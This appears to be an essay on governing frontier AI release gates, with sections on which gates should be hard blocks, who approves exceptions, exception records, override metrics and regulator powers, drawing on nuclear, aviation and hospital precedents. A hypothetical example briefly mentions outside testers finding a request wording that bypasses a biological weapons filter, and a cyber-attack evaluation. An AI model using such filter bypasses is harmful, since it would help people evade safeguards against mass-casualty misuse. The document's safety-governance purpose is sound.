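A late product launch is not an emergency in either of these senses. The closest nuclear equivalent is a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC can agree not to enforce a licence condition for a short time when obeying it would force a shutdown with no safety benefit. Shutting down a reactor has its own risks, so it is not always the safest choice.

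NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) requires a plant seeking an exception to take compensating measures, show that they leave no net increase in risk, and give a time by which it will comply again. The NRC considers a request only if the plant could not reasonably have avoided the problem and there is no time to amend the licence. A plant that knows its equipment is getting worse can't wait for it to break and then ask.

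These rules come from long experience, but nobody has run a trial to find out how much each rule contributes to safety. They also depend on engineers knowing what happens when a part breaks, and AI companies often know much less about what a failed test means.

### What each step rests on

Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, so any design for release gates relies partly on judgement. The table lists the steps of one design and the support for each.

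| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Sort gates by reversibility, severity and measurement quality | Mostly judgement, though hospital studies show that override quality varies greatly by type of alert |
| Keep hard blocks few | Some evidence, from delayed drugs and workarounds in hospitals |
| Require independent measurements | Good evidence from aircraft accidents, but no tests on AI gates |
| Choose an approver who does not own the launch | Judgement, supported by the Challenger case |
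| Set an expiry date and compensating safeguards | Long practice in aviation and nuclear power, but no trials |
| Write a record that a colleague will read | One large trial with doctors, none with executives |
| Review every override blind | Good evidence that reviewers can agree, but little on whether reviews improve later decisions |
| Publish counts | Judgement |
| Make amendment at least as hard as an override | Economic theory and the history of trade rules |

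### Which gates should be hard

A release is reversible only if the company would notice a problem and withdraw the model before serious harm occurred. Publishing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, because the company can't withdraw them. A company that needs two days to detect misuse and an hour to cut off access could stop a fraud that takes a month to prepare, but not a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

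Severity is the worst plausible harm to anyone, including people who never use the product. Measurement quality depends on how often the test fails good models or passes bad ones, and on whether another team would get the same result.

| Can the company reverse the release in time? | Severity | Design | If the measurement is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Limited | Overridable gate | Treat the result as a notice until someone repairs the test |
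| Yes | Severe | Overridable for a limited release only, with independent approval | Assume the worse result while investigating |
| No | Limited | Overridable with a second person's approval | Get another measurement before deciding |
| No | Severe | Hard block | Keep the block while investigating |

A company has to use judgement to set the boundaries. The cost model can help, but people will still disagree about how bad the harm could be.

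Even accurate gates cause a lot of delay if there are too many. If each hard block stops 5 per cent of acceptable releases, independently of the others, three blocks will stop 14 per cent of them and 20 blocks will stop 64 per cent.

Aviation has the opposite default, since anything not on the list has to work. This is practical when engineers understand each part and can usually replace it within days. Many AI tests are new and change often, so a company that made every test a hard block would soon have to ignore some or keep rewriting them.

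### Before a model reaches the gate

Two teams using different methods should measure the risk behind every hard block, and the company should name in advance who investigates if they disagree.

The developer should also run the gate's tests on early versions of the model, months before launch. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing?* (2021), a column on hospital software, cites a study of prescribing for patients with kidney disease. Alerts about new prescriptions had an effect 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent for alerts about drugs the patient was already taking. Some of those patients may have been doing well on their drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a team is probably also harder to stop once it has scheduled a launch.

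The company can write exceptions for foreseeable, minor failures in advance, as airlines do. One exception might let a release go without a translated user guide for 10 days if customers can see a short list of known problems in their own language. Staff can then approve the exception in minutes, without arguing on the eve of a launch about what is reasonable.

New release gates need checking too. The column recommends reviewing each new hospital alert after one, three and six months to see how often it appears, how often clinicians override it, and whether it has had unintended effects. The same schedule would suit a new gate.

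### Granting an exception

The approver's pay, promotion and reporting line should not depend on the launch. At OpenAI and Anthropic, where the chief executive takes part in release decisions, this would mean giving someone else the final say over exceptions.

It also helps to decide separately whether an exception is needed and whether it is safe. Nuclear plants do this when they waive limits on working hours. Under the rule as published by FindLaw, a manager must decide that the waiver is necessary for safety or security, and a supervisor must meet the worker and judge whether that person can work safely. Similarly, a product manager could explain why an AI release can't wait, while the independent approver judges whether it is safe enough.

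The company should list acceptable grounds for an exception in advance, such as a security fix that replaces a more dangerous version. A rival's launch date should not be on the list. The approver should normally refuse a request if the team could have met the gate's condition by starting on time. Otherwise teams will learn to skip safeguards and ask for exceptions.

Each exception needs an expiry date. The NRC estimates the risk of a temporary exception by multiplying the increase in the rate of reactor damage by the time the exception lasts. An AI company could use the same calculation:

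added risk = (risk per day with the exception − normal risk per day) × number of days

Suppose a missing safeguard would raise the expected number of serious misuse incidents from one to five a year. A 10-day exception would add about 0.11 incidents, and a 120-day exception would add 1.3. If a compensating safeguard, such as limiting access to known customers, prevented three of the four extra incidents, the 10-day exception would add only 0.03. These estimates will be rough for any new model, but making them requires the approver to consider how long the exception has to last.

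When the exception expires, access should end automatically unless the model has met the condition. The company could allow one extension, no longer than the original period. An expiry date is useless for published weights, which is another reason to use hard gates for the most serious risks in such releases.

### The exception record

The person requesting the exception should complete most of the record before the release, writing in sentences rather than choosing from a menu. The approver should then read it and add the decision. In the antibiotic trial, doctors had to write a reason that colleagues could see, and this reduced unnecessary prescriptions.

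| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Gate | The condition, the version of the rule, and the date of its last amendment |
| Release | The model, who will get access, and whether the company can withdraw it |
| Result | The score, the limit, the margin of error, and any conflicting measurements |
| Grounds | Why the release can't wait, with evidence |
| Alternatives | What the team could do within the rule, and why that is not enough |
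| Possible harm | The worst plausible result and who would suffer it |
| Compensating safeguards | What they are, who runs them, and when someone last tested them |
| Other open exceptions | How they might interact with this one |
| Next failure | What else would have to go wrong for this exception to become dangerous |
| Decision | The approver's name, reasons and any stake in the launch |
| Dissent | Who objected, including anyone who later gave way |
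| Expiry | The end date, what happens then, and what would end the exception sooner |
| Follow-up | Each promise, its deadline, and whether the company kept it |
| Review | The independent reviewers' verdict, which they add later |

The fields for alternatives, other open exceptions and the next failure come from the nuclear and aviation rules. The company could leave some of them out for minor updates, since people who have to fill in 14 fields every week will start pasting in old answers.

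### Measuring the quality of overrides

Independent reviewers should judge every stopped update without seeing the approver's decision. In a hypothetical year, gates stopped 60 minor updates. Reviewers later judged 40 acceptable and 20 unacceptable. The approver had overridden the gate for 30 of the acceptable updates and two of the unacceptable ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
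| Appropriate overrides | 30 of 32 overrides | 94% |
| Acceptable updates released | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Unacceptable updates released | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Exceptions with every promise kept | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Exceptions closed on time | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Stops per repair | 60 stops, 12 of which led to a useful repair | 5 |

The last measure is the number of stops per repair, adapted from one that hospital researchers use, the number of reminders needed to produce one recommended action. Patient Safety Solutions cites a study of drugs unsuitable for older patients, in which each action took 7.4 reminders in primary care clinics and 2.7 in clinics for older people. If a release gate needs far more stops per repair for one product team than for another, the test may not suit the first team's product.

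The company should publish these counts for each type of gate, along with the number of amendments. Percentages alone would be misleading. With two bad overrides out of 20 unacceptable updates, the approver's true rate of bad overrides could be from about 1 to 32 per cent.

If reviewers find that a gate has many overrides and most were appropriate, the company should repair the gate. If many were wrong, it should replace the approver or stop allowing overrides there. Hard blocks have no overrides to review, so reviewers should examine a sample of their passes and failures instead.

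### Changing the rule

An amendment should be at least as hard to get as an override, so the company should require both the independent approver and the board to agree to it, and should publish it before it takes effect. The amended rule should not apply to a model that has already taken the test.

The NRC can prefer amendments to temporary exceptions because its amendments are hard to get. They normally involve public notice and a chance to comment. The NRC can shorten or skip these steps in urgent cases, but not when the plant's operator caused the urgency by applying late.

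AI tests sometimes need quick repairs. If a team that isn't working on the launch finds an error, it should correct the test, run it again on the new model and some older ones, and publish both sets of results. Outsiders could then see whether the correction changed only the result that was blocking the launch.

### What a regulator should add

A company that adopts all of this voluntarily can drop it a year later. A regulator could make it last with three powers that current US laws mostly don't grant.

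Companies should have to send the regulator their hard-gate results before a release, perhaps 14 days ahead, because notice after the release would come too late to prevent it. For overrides at other gates, notice within 24 hours would be enough, as it is for an airline's extension. Both periods are judgement calls.

The regulator should also check the exception log against the company's deployment records, because an audit of the log alone would miss any release that nobody entered in it.

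Finally, the regulator needs the power to stop a release that fails a hard gate, or that reached the market through a skipped test or a late amendment. The conditions should be public so that the company knows what to fix. They were not public when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. The regulator should have to give written reasons, and the company should be able to appeal. If following the rule would clearly do more harm than breaking it, the regulator could allow an exception, much as the FAA can issue a special flight permit.

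### One release at three gates

A hypothetical company plans to release a model on 1 March and run it on its own servers. On 20 February, three gates report problems.

**A late documentation check.** The Portuguese user guide is unfinished. The gate is overridable because the harm is limited and the company can easily withdraw the model. A written exception already covers this case. A manager outside the launch team approves it the same day, and it lasts 10 days from the release, provided a list of known problems appears in Portuguese.

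**An ambiguous cyber test.** The model must complete no more than 20 per cent of a set of simulated attacks. The company's team measured 18 per cent (nine of 50) and an outside team measured 26 per cent (13 of 50). The combined result is 22 per cent, with a margin of error from about 15 to 31 per cent, so the true rate could be above or below the limit.

Investigators find that the outside team let the model retry after an error, as a real attacker would, so they treat the gate as failed. This gate allows an override only for a limited release, so the company plans to turn off the model's advanced hacking functions for most users. It asks to keep them on for 40 vetted security firms that are repairing a flaw in hospital software. The independent approver agrees to 30 days, provided the outside team confirms that the functions are off for everyone else and the company logs everything the 40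 firms do.

**A failed biological safeguard.** Outside testers find a way of wording requests that gets past the biological weapons filter in seven out of ten attempts. The chief executive points out that a rival will launch on 3 March and that the other two problems have solutions, but this gate is a hard block that nobody in the company can override, so the whole release waits.

Engineers rebuild the filter, and both test teams attack it again with the method that worked before and with new ones. The filter passes on 22 March, and the company releases the model two days later, after a 23-day delay. By then the Portuguese guide is ready, so the company never uses the documentation exception. The approver checks that the hospital software still needs repairs before the cyber exception begins, and that exception ends on 23 April.

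If the testers had switched the filter off by mistake, they would have repeated the test with it on. A pass would have ended the block without the need for an exception.

Months later, reviewers judge the cyber exception appropriate on the evidence the approver had. They also find that the company failed to log the activity of two of the 40 firms for the first week, which they record separately as a broken promise.

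### Objections

**The log could reveal secrets.** A detailed record of a failed safeguard could help an attacker. The company can publish counts at once, give auditors the full record, and release the details after it has fixed the problem. Anthropic already has a useful rule for redactions in its Risk Reports: it discloses that each one exists and aims to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers who examine a report comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified.

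Lawyers may still advise executives to write as little as possible, because a frank record could be used against the company in court. A regulator could reduce this problem by punishing an unrecorded override much more severely than a recorded one that turned out badly, though some records would probably remain vague.

The process would cause delay. Most minor exceptions should take minutes if the company has written them in advance. For urgent fixes, an approver should always be on call, with a deputy who takes over if the approver does not answer within an hour. In the example of 60 stopped updates a year, spending two hours on each would take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. Hard blocks can cause much longer delays, which no process can remove without also removing the protection.

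**The approver would be independent only in name.** An approver who works for the company may be reluctant to rule against it. A fixed term, pay that does not depend on sales, and protection from dismissal by the chief executive would help. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers go further. The reviewing organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and success. The reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Few people who understand frontier models well would meet all of these conditions.

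An auditor can test an approver's independence by mixing a few fake, seriously flawed requests with the real ones for minor updates. An approver who grants most of the fakes is not much of a check. This would not work for major releases, which are too rare and too well known to fake. For those, the regulator's power to stop a release is better protection than any rule about who may serve as approver.
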